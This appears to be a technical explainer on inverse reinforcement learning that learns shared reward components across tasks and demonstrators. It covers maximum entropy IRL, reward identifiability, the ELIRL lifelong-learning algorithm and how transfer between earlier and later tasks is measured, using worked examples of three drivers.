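# Transferring shared reward components across tasks and demonstrators

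## Inverse reinforcement learning and what rewards can share

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a demonstrator wants from how it acts. The demonstrator can be a person, an animal or a machine. The result is a reward function, which scores how good each situation is from the demonstrator's point of view. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes how researchers have used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flights, predict taxi drivers' routes and anticipate how pedestrians will interact. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could work out the costs that the controller was minimising. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave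 the problem an early formal treatment in machine learning.

Most IRL methods learn each reward from scratch. A researcher who records fifty drivers then has fifty separate problems to solve, even though nearly all drivers want to avoid near misses and reach their destinations. Methods that transfer shared reward components learn from many people and tasks which components the rewards have in common, then describe each new reward as a combination of them. With the right components, each driver needs to supply fewer demonstrations, but if the components are wrong or too few, the method can't represent some drivers' preferences.

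### The decision problem and its inverse

IRL usually models behaviour as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. A *state* describes the current situation, such as a car's lane, its speed and the positions of the cars around it. An *action* is a choice open to the demonstrator, such as changing lane, speeding up or braking. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The *reward* scores each state or each state-action pair. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead has about 35% of the weight of the same reward now.

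A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the average discounted sum of rewards it earns. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for a policy of high value. In IRL, everything in the decision problem except the reward is known, and the researcher looks for a reward that explains a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A *task* is one decision problem with one reward function, so two drivers on the same road with different rewards are two tasks. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention.

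Copying the policy directly would often be simpler than inferring the reward, but a policy mixes what people want with their circumstances. Tran and colleagues give the example of a city that shuts down a train line. A record of commuters' old routes is little help because those routes no longer exist, but a planner who has estimated how each commuter weighs speed, cost and crowding can work out where they will go instead.

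### Maximum entropy IRL

Much of the later work builds on a method from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from reward features, measurable properties of a state on which the reward depends, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = θ · x(s)

Here x(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and θ is the list of weights, one per feature. The reward of a trajectory ζ is θ · x(ζ), where x(ζ) is the sum of x(s) over the states in ζ.

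People do not always take the best path, so the method assigns a probability to every path. Many probability distributions would reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, the one that shows no preference among paths beyond what those averages require. It has a simple form:

P(ζ) = exp(θ · x(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all paths. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. This formula holds for deterministic dynamics. When actions have random outcomes, the method multiplies in the transition probabilities and assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour, which is an approximation.

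Learning means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is a difference between two sets of feature counts:

gradient = x̃ − Σₛ D(s) x(s)

The first term, x̃, is the demonstrator's average feature total. The second is the total the current weights predict, where D(s) is the expected number of visits to state s. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, works backwards from the end of the paths to find the action probabilities those weights imply, then works forwards to find D(s) and compares the two totals. If the demonstrator spends more time in the left lane than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the left-lane weight. It stops when the totals match. With deterministic dynamics, the likelihood has no suboptimal local maxima where the search could get stuck. However, every step requires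 solving the decision problem again, and this must be repeated for every task.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 road features. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route. They fitted a single set of weights to all drivers and destinations, which assumes that all drivers have the same preferences. Fitting each driver separately is the opposite extreme, and methods that share reward components fall in between.

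### Three drivers, two components

A simplified version of a simulation from *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, 2018) illustrates the middle ground. In the original simulation, 100 artificial drivers on a three-lane highway differ in their favourite lane and speed.

Suppose the reward depends on closeness to other cars, speed, and time in the left lane, and every driver's weights on these features combine two shared components, (−2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first component favors brisk but careful driving, with one unit of closeness canceling two units of speed. The second favors the left lane. Together the components form a *reward basis*, and a driver's *coefficients* are the amounts of each component in that driver's weights.

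| Driver | Coefficients | Weights (closeness, speed, left lane) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 1) | (−2, 1, 1) |
| Ben | (3, 0) | (−6, 3, 0) |
| Cora | (2, −1) | (−4, 2, −1) |

The three weight vectors have *low rank* because two components are enough to build them all, even though each vector has three entries. Each driver now comes up behind a slower car and chooses among three manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Closeness | Speed | Left lane |
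|---|---|---|---|
| Follow at a distance | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tailgate | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Overtake | 1 | 4 | 2 |

For Ana, following is worth 2, tailgating 1 and overtaking 4, so the maximum entropy formula predicts that she overtakes about 84% of the time. It predicts 49% for Ben and 11% for Cora. Ben's large coefficient may mean that he cares more than the others about brisk and careful driving, or that he has the same tastes and acts on them more consistently. Maximum entropy IRL fixes the amount of randomness in advance, so a difference in consistency between people appears as a difference in the size of their rewards.

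### Why behaviour does not pin down one reward

Suppose a researcher has watched Ana make this choice thousands of times and knows her probabilities exactly. The researcher can infer that overtaking is worth 2 more to her than following, and tailgating 1 less, but these two differences don't determine her three weights. Ana's true weights for closeness, speed and the left lane (−2, 1, 1) fit both, and so do the weights (0, −1, 2) of someone who doesn't mind closeness, dislikes speed and loves the left lane. More recordings of the same three manoeuvres will never distinguish the two, even though on a road with no left lane Ana would speed up and the other person would slow down.

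The shared basis rules out the false answer (0, −1, 2), because no combination of (−2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produces it. The two facts are then enough to determine Ana's two coefficients. But the basis helps only if it can express a driver's weights. It cannot express (0, 1, 0), the weights of a driver who likes speed and is indifferent to closeness.

The ambiguity goes deeper than a shortage of manoeuvres. Ng and Russell already described the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and the set includes useless members: a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The maximum entropy assumption excludes that one, since under a zero reward all paths would be equally likely, but it does not leave a single reward standing. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains for an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus, of weight λ, for the entropy of its own choices.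 Every reward that produces the policy π has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over where action a may lead, and v is any function of the state whatsoever. The v terms add a bonus for being in a state and charge for it, at the discounted rate, on the actions that lead there. Along a path the bonuses and charges cancel, apart from the bonus at the starting state, which no choice can affect. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions the reward has 40 entries, the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers (the probabilities in each state must add up to 1), and 10 remain free.

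Using weighted features reduces this freedom, because most choices of v are not weighted sums of the features, but it can introduce other redundancies. The highway simulation of Mendez and colleagues has one indicator for each of its three lanes. A car is always in exactly one lane, so raising all three lane weights by 5 adds 5 to the reward in every state and changes no driver's behavior.

Observers can narrow the range of possible rewards by collecting more varied data or by imposing a convention. Cao and colleagues proved that a reward can be recovered up to a constant if behaviour under it is observed with two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Tran and colleagues use a normalisation that selects one reward from each set of equivalent rewards. Any method that compares or averages people's rewards needs a convention like this, since otherwise two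 drivers who want the same things could be assigned quite different weights.

Another source of error, which no convention removes, is the assumed link between reward and behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual assumptions oversimplify human behaviour. Most IRL work assumes exponential discounting and risk neutrality, for instance, while behavioural research suggests that people often depart from both. Data from more drivers will average out individual quirks, but not an error in the model that applies to all of them.

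### What it costs to start from nothing

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quantify how much data a separate fit needs. When the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, the squared error in a reward's d weights shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. Errors in the weights are measured by how much they change behaviour. They also prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, so no estimator can avoid the dependence on d. Twice as many features therefore require about twice as many demonstrations for the same accuracy.

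The highway simulation has 71 features, and Mendez and colleagues gave their algorithms 256 trajectories per driver. If two known components were enough to describe every driver, each driver would have 2 unknown numbers instead of 71, and under the d/n rule, learning each driver's reward would take about one thirty-fifth as many demonstrations. This is a best case, because the highway's dynamics are random and, in practice, an algorithm must first learn the components from other drivers' data.

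Imitating a demonstrator in a familiar setting takes fewer demonstrations than recovering the reward weights. The error bounds that Ziebart and colleagues give for the average feature counts grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, and a learner that matches those counts earns as much reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. The learner needs many demonstrations when the weights themselves matter, as they do for a prediction about a new road.

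Another difficulty, besides the number of trajectories, is that each person's trajectories cover only part of the world. Tran and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a demonstrator who acts rather randomly visits many states but reveals only faint preferences in each, while a consistent one reveals clear preferences but visits few states. Ben, the most consistent of the three drivers, tailgates about one time in forty, so a short recording may contain no tailgating. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about robots, since demonstrating how to open every kind of door is impractical.

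### Three forms of sharing

Write θᵢ for the weights of driver i. Most of the methods that reuse reward structure fit one of three patterns, or mix them.

| Form | Equation | Learned from the group | Particular to the driver | Ana's weights (−2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis times coefficients | θᵢ = L wᵢ | the components, the columns of L | a few coefficients wᵢ | 1 × (−2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) |
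| Group mean plus deviation | θᵢ = μ + δᵢ | the mean μ and the usual spread around it | a deviation δᵢ | (−4, 2, 0) + (2, −1, 1) |
| Common reward plus personal reward | θᵢ = c + pᵢ | the common part c | a personal part pᵢ | (−2, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) |

The shared basis saves the most data because each driver adds only a few unknown weights. It is also the most restrictive option, since it cannot represent a reward outside the span of its components, however much data the driver supplies.

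A group mean plus an individual deviation can represent any driver's reward over the features, because the deviation has one entry per feature. A *hierarchical prior*, a probability distribution over individual rewards whose own parameters come from the group, reduces the data needed from each driver. When a driver has little data, the estimate stays near the mean. This pull is called *shrinkage*, and it weakens as the driver's own data accumulate. The mean need not match any driver's reward. In the example it is (−4, 2, 0), with no lane preference, while Ana likes the left lane and Cora avoids it.

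The third equation has the same algebra as the second but a different meaning. The common part c is something every driver wants, such as avoiding a crash. The personal part is a reward in its own right and is not assumed to be small or to average out to zero. The split is ambiguous, as rewards themselves are, because moving (0, 0, 1) from every personal part to the common part leaves each driver's total unchanged. Methods of this type therefore need further evidence or assumptions to separate the common reward from the personal ones.

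All three forms give each driver a separate reward, and these rewards can vary continuously. By contrast, Tran and colleagues describe older multi-intention methods as sorting demonstrators into a few discrete clusters, with one reward per cluster.

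## Lifelong learning of a shared reward basis

A learner that does not know the components in advance has to estimate them while it also estimates each driver's coefficients.

In an early attempt, *Feature learning for multi-task inverse reinforcement learning* (Mangin and Oudeyer, 2014) wrote each task's weights as a dictionary of primitive rewards multiplied by mixing coefficients, and alternated between improving the dictionary and the coefficients. On a 10-by-10 grid, with 100 tasks built from five hidden components, this beat fitting each task separately when there were many tasks and a moderate number of demonstrations of each. It also learned a new task better from a single demonstration. However, the method needs all the tasks at once and must solve every task's decision problem again each time it adjusts the dictionary.

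Mendez and colleagues wanted a learner that could learn tasks one after another, without knowing how many would come, and perform any earlier task on request. For example, a household robot's owner might teach it to load the dishwasher and later to set the table. Their algorithm, Efficient Lifelong IRL (ELIRL), combines maximum entropy IRL with a method that Ruvolo and Eaton (2013) developed in *ELLA* for supervised learning, where the learner predicts labels, such as exam scores, from examples.

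### The objective

ELIRL writes the weights of task t as

θ(t) = L s(t)

The matrix L has one row for each of the d features and one column for each of the k components. The vector s(t) holds the task's k coefficients, labeled w in the table of sharing forms. In the three-driver example, d is 3, k is 2, and the columns of L are (−2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

In the highway simulation, a shared basis can reduce the number of parameters to estimate. Each of the 100 drivers prefers either the left or the right lane and either the second or the fourth of four speeds, so four components can build every driver's reward. Fitting each driver separately requires estimating 7,100 weights (71 per driver), while a shared basis has 284 entries in L and 400 coefficients, half of which are zero.

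ELIRL places a Laplace prior on the coefficients, proportional to exp(−μ|s|) for each one. Its sharp peak at zero makes many of the best-fitting coefficients exactly zero. The entries of L get a Gaussian prior, proportional to exp(−Nλ‖L‖²), where ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared entries and N is the number of tasks so far. If L had no prior, it would grow without limit, because making L ten times larger and every coefficient ten times smaller leaves the rewards unchanged and cuts the penalty on the coefficients by 90%.

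Multiplying the priors by the likelihood of all the demonstrations, taking logarithms and flipping the sign gives the joint objective:

minimise over L: (1/N) Σₜ min over s(t) { fₜ(L s(t)) + μ‖s(t)‖₁ } + λ‖L‖²

Here ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and fₜ(θ) is the average of −log P(ζ | θ) over the task's nₜ trajectories. Mendez and colleagues use the average so that each task counts equally. A driver with ten recordings therefore influences L as much as a driver with a thousand, and the μ penalty shrinks a driver's coefficients towards zero just as strongly as that driver's data accumulate. Their experiments don't test this choice, because all tasks in an environment had the same number of demonstrations.

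The objective is convex in L when the coefficients are fixed, and in the coefficients when L is fixed, but not in both together. The pairs (L, s) and (−L, −s) give the same reward and so score equally well, but their midpoint gives zero reward everywhere, which fits worse. A joint search can therefore end in a local optimum. It would also be slow, because evaluating fₜ at new weights requires solving a decision problem, and the objective sums over every task so far.

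### Summarising a task with a vector and a matrix

ELIRL avoids most of this work by condensing each task's demonstrations. It first runs ordinary maximum entropy IRL on the new task alone, which gives α(t), the weights that best explain that task's own demonstrations. It then replaces fₜ with its second-order Taylor approximation around α:

fₜ(θ) ≈ fₜ(α) + ½ (θ − α)ᵀ H (θ − α)

There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. The constant does not affect the search, and Mendez and colleagues also drop the ½, which has the same effect as halving μ and λ. This leaves the misfit (α − Ls)ᵀH(α − Ls). The Hessian H, a d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from α in each direction.

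For maximum entropy IRL, H is the covariance of the feature totals over the paths that the model predicts:

H = E[x(ζ) x(ζ)ᵀ] − E[x(ζ)] E[x(ζ)]ᵀ

Under H, errors in a direction count heavily if the likely paths differ widely along it, and not at all if all paths score the same along it. Ana's three manoeuvres, following, tailgating and overtaking, all score −4 along (2, −2, 1), so errors in that direction don't count. This direction is also exactly the difference between Ana's true weights (−2, 1, 1) and the lookalike weights (0, −1, 2), which predict the same choices. If the single-task fit returns the lookalike, the search over coefficients therefore still ends near Ana's true values of (1, 1), given a light penalty. With ordinary distance in place of H, the best coefficients for the lookalike would be (−0.2, 2), and the rebuilt reward would describe someone who enjoys closeness and dislikes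 speed.

Mangin and Oudeyer tried fitting each task separately and then extracting a dictionary with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the weight vectors vary most. The resulting dictionary was poor, though it made a good starting point for their own algorithm. Their explanation was that distance between weight vectors is the wrong measure when many different weights produce the same behaviour.

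H is difficult to compute exactly because it depends on products of feature totals over whole paths, which cannot be computed from the expected state visit counts used for the gradient in maximum entropy IRL. ELIRL therefore solves the decision problem for α, samples M paths from the resulting policy and takes the covariance of their feature totals. A sample of M paths can constrain at most M − 1 directions, so with 71 features, 71 or fewer paths would leave errors in some directions unpenalized.

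The Taylor approximation is least reliable when a driver supplies few demonstrations, which is when sharing should help most. Suppose Ana overtakes in all five of her recordings. No finite weights maximize the likelihood, which keeps rising as the reward for overtaking grows. As that reward grows, the predicted path becomes nearly certain, and the covariance and H shrink towards zero. If the fit runs to the end, misfit adds almost nothing to the objective, so the penalty sets both coefficients to zero. With μ = 0.2, the exact objective would give Ana a left-lane coefficient of about 1.4 from the same recordings. Stopping the single-task fit early keeps the coefficients from going to zero, but then α depends on when it stopped.

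### One update by hand

Suppose L already contains the two components and Ana arrives as a new task. Her single-task estimate is α = (−2.2, 0.8, 1.1), against true weights of (−2, 1, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, let H be the identity matrix, so that errors in all directions count equally, and let μ = 0.2. ELIRL then chooses the two coefficients that minimise

0.2(|s₁| + |s₂|) + (−2.2 + 2s₁)² + (0.8 − s₁)² + (1.1 − s₂)²

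Setting the derivatives to zero gives 10s₁ = 10.2 and 2s₂ = 2, so the coefficients are 1.02 and 1.00. The rebuilt weights are

1.02 × (−2, 1, 0) + 1.00 × (0, 0, 1) = (−2.04, 1.02, 1.00)

The distance from the truth falls from 0.30 to about 0.04. Most of the gain comes from the basis. The error in α made Ana look more averse to closeness and less fond of speed, and no combination of the two components can produce that pattern, so the rebuilding step removes it. The rest of the gain is luck, because the estimate happened to overstate both coefficients and the penalty μ shrinks them. Had the left-lane estimate been 0.9, the penalty would have moved it to 0.8, further from the truth. The penalty would also set the coefficient to exactly zero for any driver whose estimated left-lane weight is between −0.1 and 0.1.

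μ has to be chosen relative to the size of H. With Ana's real H for a single choice among the three manoeuvres, μ = 0.2 would set her first coefficient to zero, because she almost never tailgates and so her choices give little information about that component.

ELIRL then updates L, holding all coefficients fixed. When H is the identity, the best L has a simple form:

L = (Σₜ α(t) s(t)ᵀ) (Σₜ s(t) s(t)ᵀ + NλI)⁻¹

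where I is the identity matrix. Suppose Ben and Cora came before Ana, with exact estimates and coefficients (3, 0) and (2, −1), and suppose λ is negligible. After Ana's update the components become (−2.02, 0.98, 0.01) and (−0.09, −0.12, 1.06). The left-lane component moves more because only Cora and Ana use it.

Cora's rebuilt weights also change, from (−4, 2, −1) to (−3.95, 2.07, −1.03), although nobody has recorded her driving again. Her estimate was exact before, so the change makes it worse. If the earlier estimates had been noisy, as real ones are, Ana's data could have made them more accurate.

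### Why the cost per task stays flat

The formula for L sums over all past tasks, but ELIRL never needs to revisit them. Following Ruvolo and Eaton, it can keep two running totals. One is a table A with a row and a column for every entry of L, and the other is a list b with one number for every entry. Each new task adds sᵢsⱼH to the block of A that belongs to components i and j, and sᵢHα to the part of b that belongs to component i. The new L is then the solution of the linear system

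(A/N + λI) vec(L) = b/N

where vec(L) is the columns of L stacked into one list. For the highway with four components, A has 284 rows and 284 columns whether the learner has met ten drivers or ten thousand. When an old task supplies more data, Ruvolo and Eaton's algorithm subtracts the task's previous contribution and adds the new one.

Mendez and colleagues give the time for one new task as

O(i ξ(d, |A|, |S|) + M h + M d² + k² d³)

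The first term is the single-task fit, which runs for i iterations. Each iteration takes ξ computation, an amount that depends on the numbers of features, actions and states. (|A| is the number of actions and is unrelated to the running total.) The next two terms cover sampling M paths of length h and computing their covariance, and the last covers updating s and L. None of the terms depends on the number of tasks N.

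ELIRL runs a full single-task fit on every task, so it can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but its computing time is never below that of its base learner. Computing time also grows quickly with the number of features, since doubling d multiplies the last term of the formula by eight. Solving the linear system directly would take time on the order of k³d³, and Ruvolo and Eaton avoid the extra factor of k by updating a stored decomposition of A.

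### What the convergence proof covers

ELIRL's guarantee comes from Ruvolo and Eaton's proof for ELLA. The proof assumes that tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution, with bounded α and H, and that each task has a unique set of best coefficients. Under these conditions, the change in L between consecutive tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The average loss with old, frozen coefficients converges to the average loss with freshly optimised ones, and L approaches the set of stationary points of the expected loss.

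One useless stationary point is L = 0. When every column is tiny, the penalty μ keeps all the coefficients at zero, so no task's loss makes the columns grow, and the penalty λ shrinks them further. Ruvolo and Eaton's algorithm guards against this by reinitializing any column that has become all zeros. Mendez and colleagues describe the limit as a local optimum. This is slightly more than the proof establishes, and it would not rule out L = 0, which is also a local optimum.

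The proof also uses the approximate expected cost. It does not bound the gap between the quadratic approximation and the true likelihood, or the error from sampling H, and a reviewer of Mendez and colleagues' paper found it unclear what guarantees remain after these steps. If a wrong model of behaviour biases every α, L will absorb that bias. The assumption of a fixed distribution would fail for a robot whose owner teaches easy chores first and hard ones later.

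Ruvolo and Eaton compared ELLA with a batch method that optimises all tasks together. The real datasets covered exam scores at 139 London schools, land-mine detection in 29 regions and facial movement recognition. ELLA reached 98.9% to 99.7% of the batch method's accuracy and ran at least 1,350 times faster. Fitting each task separately reached 97.2% to 98.0% of the batch method's accuracy, so sharing a basis added only about two percentage points. On synthetic tasks built from a true shared basis, sharing added nearly five points.

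This evidence supports the online shortcut more than its use in IRL. The Taylor approximation is exact for linear regression, so the exam scores do not test it. The classification tasks do test it, but none of them involves a decision problem or reward ambiguity.

### Refreshing old coefficients

ELIRL computes a task's coefficients once, when it learns the task. Later tasks change L, so the old coefficients may no longer suit the new L. The proof still holds because the early tasks' share of the average shrinks toward zero, but those tasks may still have unsuitable coefficients.

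Mendez and colleagues therefore add an optional step. When ELIRL performs an old task, it can recompute the coefficients using the current L and the stored α and H. This needs no new demonstrations or new run of maximum entropy IRL, only a small regression with an absolute-value penalty (a *LASSO*) that takes O(d³ + kd² + dk²) time. For Cora, leaving the penalty aside, the step would change the coefficients from (2, −1) to about (2.01, −0.96) and reduce the distance between her rebuilt and true weights from 0.10 to 0.08. It cannot remove the remaining error, because Ana's noisy data tilted the basis and Cora's true weights no longer lie in its span.

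The step requires storage that grows with the number of tasks, but the time to learn a new task stays constant. In the highway simulation, H alone has 5,041 entries for each driver, nearly half of them duplicates.

### Many bases give the same rewards

The components themselves are ambiguous, even when the rewards are not. Take any invertible k-by-k matrix Q, replace L with LQ and replace every s with Q⁻¹s. The product does not change:

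(LQ)(Q⁻¹s) = Ls

In the drivers example, the components (−2, 1, 1) and (−2, 1, −1) work just as well as the original pair.

| Driver | Weights | Coefficients on (−2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | Coefficients on (−2, 1, 1) and (−2, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (−2, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Ben | (−6, 3, 0) | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Cora | (−4, 2, −1) | (2, −1) | (0.5, 1.5) |

In the original basis Ben is the driver with a single interest, and in the other basis it is Ana. Both bases predict identical behaviour on every road. A coefficient therefore has meaning only relative to its basis, and it would be a mistake to compare coefficients from two separately trained systems.

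Sparsity removes much of this freedom. If both L and s had Gaussian priors, rotating the basis and coefficients together would leave the whole objective unchanged, because a rotation preserves sums of squares. The Laplace prior instead penalizes the sum of absolute values, which a rotation can change. For example, rotating the coefficients (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41. In the highway simulation, where every driver uses two components out of four, most mixtures of the components would make more coefficients non-zero and raise the penalty. The balance between μ and λ also fixes the scale of each column. The columns can still be reordered or have their signs flipped, because making the same change to the coefficients leaves both penalties unchanged.

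When most people use most components, the sparsity penalty does little to distinguish one basis from another. For the three drivers, if each column is scaled to minimize its penalty, the total penalty of the second basis is less than 5% above that of the first. A little noise in the estimates could reverse which basis has the lower penalty.

Some of the components that ELIRL learned mixed several colours. In Objectworld, a simulated grid with coloured objects, each task rewards the areas around objects of two to four colours out of five, so ideally each component would describe one colour. Of the components that Mendez and colleagues show, one covers orange alone, but another covers green and yellow, and a third covers green, blue and yellow. This is probably because tasks that use up to four of the five colours are not very sparse. Mixed components do not harm the rewards as long as they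 span the right space, but it would be wrong to interpret the third as a preference for green alone.

Mangin and Oudeyer placed no such constraint on their dictionary. They suggested that later work could impose sparsity or require nonnegative coefficients, which would let a behaviour add components but not subtract them. Nonnegative coefficients would make components easier to interpret, but they would rule out Cora's −1 on the left lane, and the basis would need a separate component for avoiding that lane. Negative coefficients also help in a case that a reviewer of Mendez and colleagues' paper raised, where a robot should not drop things when it carries a tray but should when it empties rubbish into a bin. One component for dropping objects can serve both tasks with opposite signs.

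### Choosing the number of components

If k is too small, the basis cannot represent some drivers' rewards. If k equals the number of features, L can be the identity matrix, in which case each driver's reward is fit separately. For values in between, the Laplace prior keeps the weights on unneeded components at zero for most tasks, but each extra component still adds computation to the update of L.

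Mendez and colleagues chose k using their knowledge of the simulated environments, whose rewards they had built themselves. A reviewer asked for guidelines for other domains, but the published paper offers none. Ruvolo and Eaton used a more general procedure for ELLA. They tried values of k from 1 to the smaller of 10 and a quarter of the number of tasks, and kept the value with the best accuracy on held-out training data. IRL could use the same procedure, scoring each value by the likelihood of held-out trajectories. But the procedure needs a collection of tasks at the outset, which a lifelong learner does not have, and Ruvolo and Eaton left automatic adjustment of k to future work.

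The starting point also matters because the objective has local optima. In their experiments, Mendez and colleagues initialized the columns of L with the single-task estimates of the first k tasks. If the first two drivers were Ben and someone with the same tastes at half the strength, the initial basis would contain only one direction, and later updates would have to add the left-lane component.

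### Different feature spaces and continuous states

The version of ELIRL described so far assumes that all tasks have the same features. A robot with different sensors, or a grid with a different set of colours, breaks that assumption. Mendez and colleagues handle this with an extension that adapts a method for reinforcement learning by Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues, in *Autonomous Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer in Lifelong Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. Tasks fall into groups, and all tasks in group g have the same features. The weights become

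θ(t) = Ψ(g) L s(t)

where Ψ(g) is a matrix that translates the shared components into the features of group g. For the product to exist, Ψ(g) needs as many columns as L has rows, although the paper's appendix gives it k columns. A Gaussian prior keeps the entries of Ψ(g) small, and the learner estimates them along with L and s. Each group adds a whole matrix of unknowns, so a group with only one or two tasks gives the learner little to fit the matrix with. The extension also adds another layer of ambiguity, because an invertible mixture can now pass between Ψ(g) and L without changing any reward.

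Continuous states pose a different problem. The sum over paths in Z(θ) is infeasible when positions and speeds vary continuously. Mendez and colleagues replace the base learner with an approximate method by Levine and Koltun, which looks only at the reward near the demonstrated path. For a path ζ it uses

log P(ζ) ≈ ½ gᵀ R⁻¹ g + ½ log|−R| − (m/2) log 2π

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the demonstrator's actions, R is the corresponding table of second derivatives and m is the number of action dimensions. Near a peak of the reward R is negative, so a large gradient lowers the probability: if small changes to the actions would have earned much more, the path is a poor match for that reward. The demonstrator therefore has to be only locally optimal, which suits people who steer well but choose a roundabout route. The price is that the method requires deterministic dynamics.

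The rest of ELIRL does not change. ELIRL can use any IRL method as its base learner that supplies a best estimate α and the second derivatives H of its loss with respect to the reward weights, so the extension mainly required a formula for H.

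## Evidence that earlier and later tasks help each other

If ELIRL works as intended, data from earlier drivers should help it learn a new driver's reward function, and data from the new driver should also improve the reward functions it learned earlier. These two effects need to be measured separately.

### Measuring transfer

Write e(i, j) for the learner's error on task i after it has learned tasks 1 to j, and e(i, alone) for its error when it learns task i separately. With N tasks in all:

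forward transfer on task i = e(i, alone) − e(i, i)

backward transfer on task i = e(i, i) − e(i, N)

total effect of sharing on task i = e(i, alone) − e(i, N)

Total transfer is the sum of forward and backward transfer. If the total is below zero, sharing made the result on that task worse, and the amount below zero is the size of the negative transfer. Researchers also use "negative transfer" when only the forward or the backward part is below zero, and they often call negative backward transfer *forgetting*.

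Suppose a learner meets Ben, Cora and Ana in that order and makes these errors (the numbers are invented):

| Driver | Learned alone | After Ben | After Cora | After Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Cora | 0.30 | | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Ana | 0.30 | | | 0.15 |

Ben comes first, so his forward transfer is 0, but his backward transfer is 0.10. Cora gains 0.05 from Ben's data and loses 0.03 when Ana's data change the basis. Her backward transfer is therefore negative, but her error is still 0.02 lower than if the learner had fitted her separately. If her error had risen to 0.35, it would have been 0.05 higher than with separate fitting. The last driver has no backward transfer because no data come later, so the average backward transfer over the other two is (0.10 − 0.03)/2 = 0.035.

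*Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020) defines forward and backward transfer in much the same way, as differences in loss. When a higher score is better, the order of subtraction is reversed. *LifeMem* (2026), a study of language-model agents, also divides the difference by the task's earlier score, which makes benchmarks with different scales comparable. In its example, an agent's score on one set of web-browsing tasks falls from 77.08 to 75.00 after the agent learns another set, a backward transfer of −2.70%.

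### How Mendez and colleagues tested ELIRL

Mendez and colleagues used two simulated environments in which they could create any number of tasks and knew the true reward of each. One of them, Objectworld, is a 32-by-32 grid where an object's outer colour sets the reward in the 5-by-5 square around it. Each object also has one of two inner colours, which are distractors with no effect on the reward. For each of the 100 tasks, they drew a reward between −10 and 5 for each of the two to four colours that matter, so the same colour can attract one demonstrator and repel another. The 217 features record the distance to the nearest object of each colour.

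In Highway, each driver's lane and speed preferences have strengths drawn between 0 and 5. In both environments, an action works as planned 70% of the time and otherwise has a random outcome.

Mendez and colleagues produced the demonstrations by solving each decision problem with its true reward and recording 16-step runs of the optimal policy. They gave every learner 32 runs per task in Objectworld and 256 in Highway. The Objectworld runs total 512 steps per task on a grid of 1,024 cells, which leaves much of each map out of the data.

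The experiments compared ELIRL with two methods that learn each task separately: maximum entropy IRL, which is also ELIRL's base learner, and Gaussian-process IRL, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, which can represent rewards that are nonlinear in the features. ELIRL was tested both with the coefficients it computed when it first learned each task and with coefficients recomputed later.

They measured error in two ways:

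- *Reward difference* is the distance between the learned and the true reward after standardising both, which removes differences in average level and overall scale.
- *Value difference* compares the expected return of a policy trained on the learned reward with that of a policy trained on the true one.

The two measures can conflict because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Standardising also hides any error in the strength of a preference. If a driver had the same tastes as Ben at a third of the strength, a learner that gave that driver Ben's weights would still score a perfect reward difference.

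Mendez and colleagues measured both errors on a new random layout of each task, so a learner could not do well by memorising the map it had seen. They repeated the experiment with 20 random task orders.

### More tasks, lower error

They trained the basis L on between 10 and 100 tasks and measured the average error over all 100 each time. ELIRL still fitted coefficients for each task outside the training set, using that task's own demonstrations, but those tasks had no influence on L.

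ELIRL's error fell as the number of training tasks grew. Once L had been trained on enough tasks, ELIRL recovered rewards more accurately than maximum entropy IRL, and the policies trained on those rewards earned higher returns. With refreshed coefficients, it also outperformed Gaussian-process IRL. Mendez and colleagues plot these errors but do not quantify the gains in the text, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

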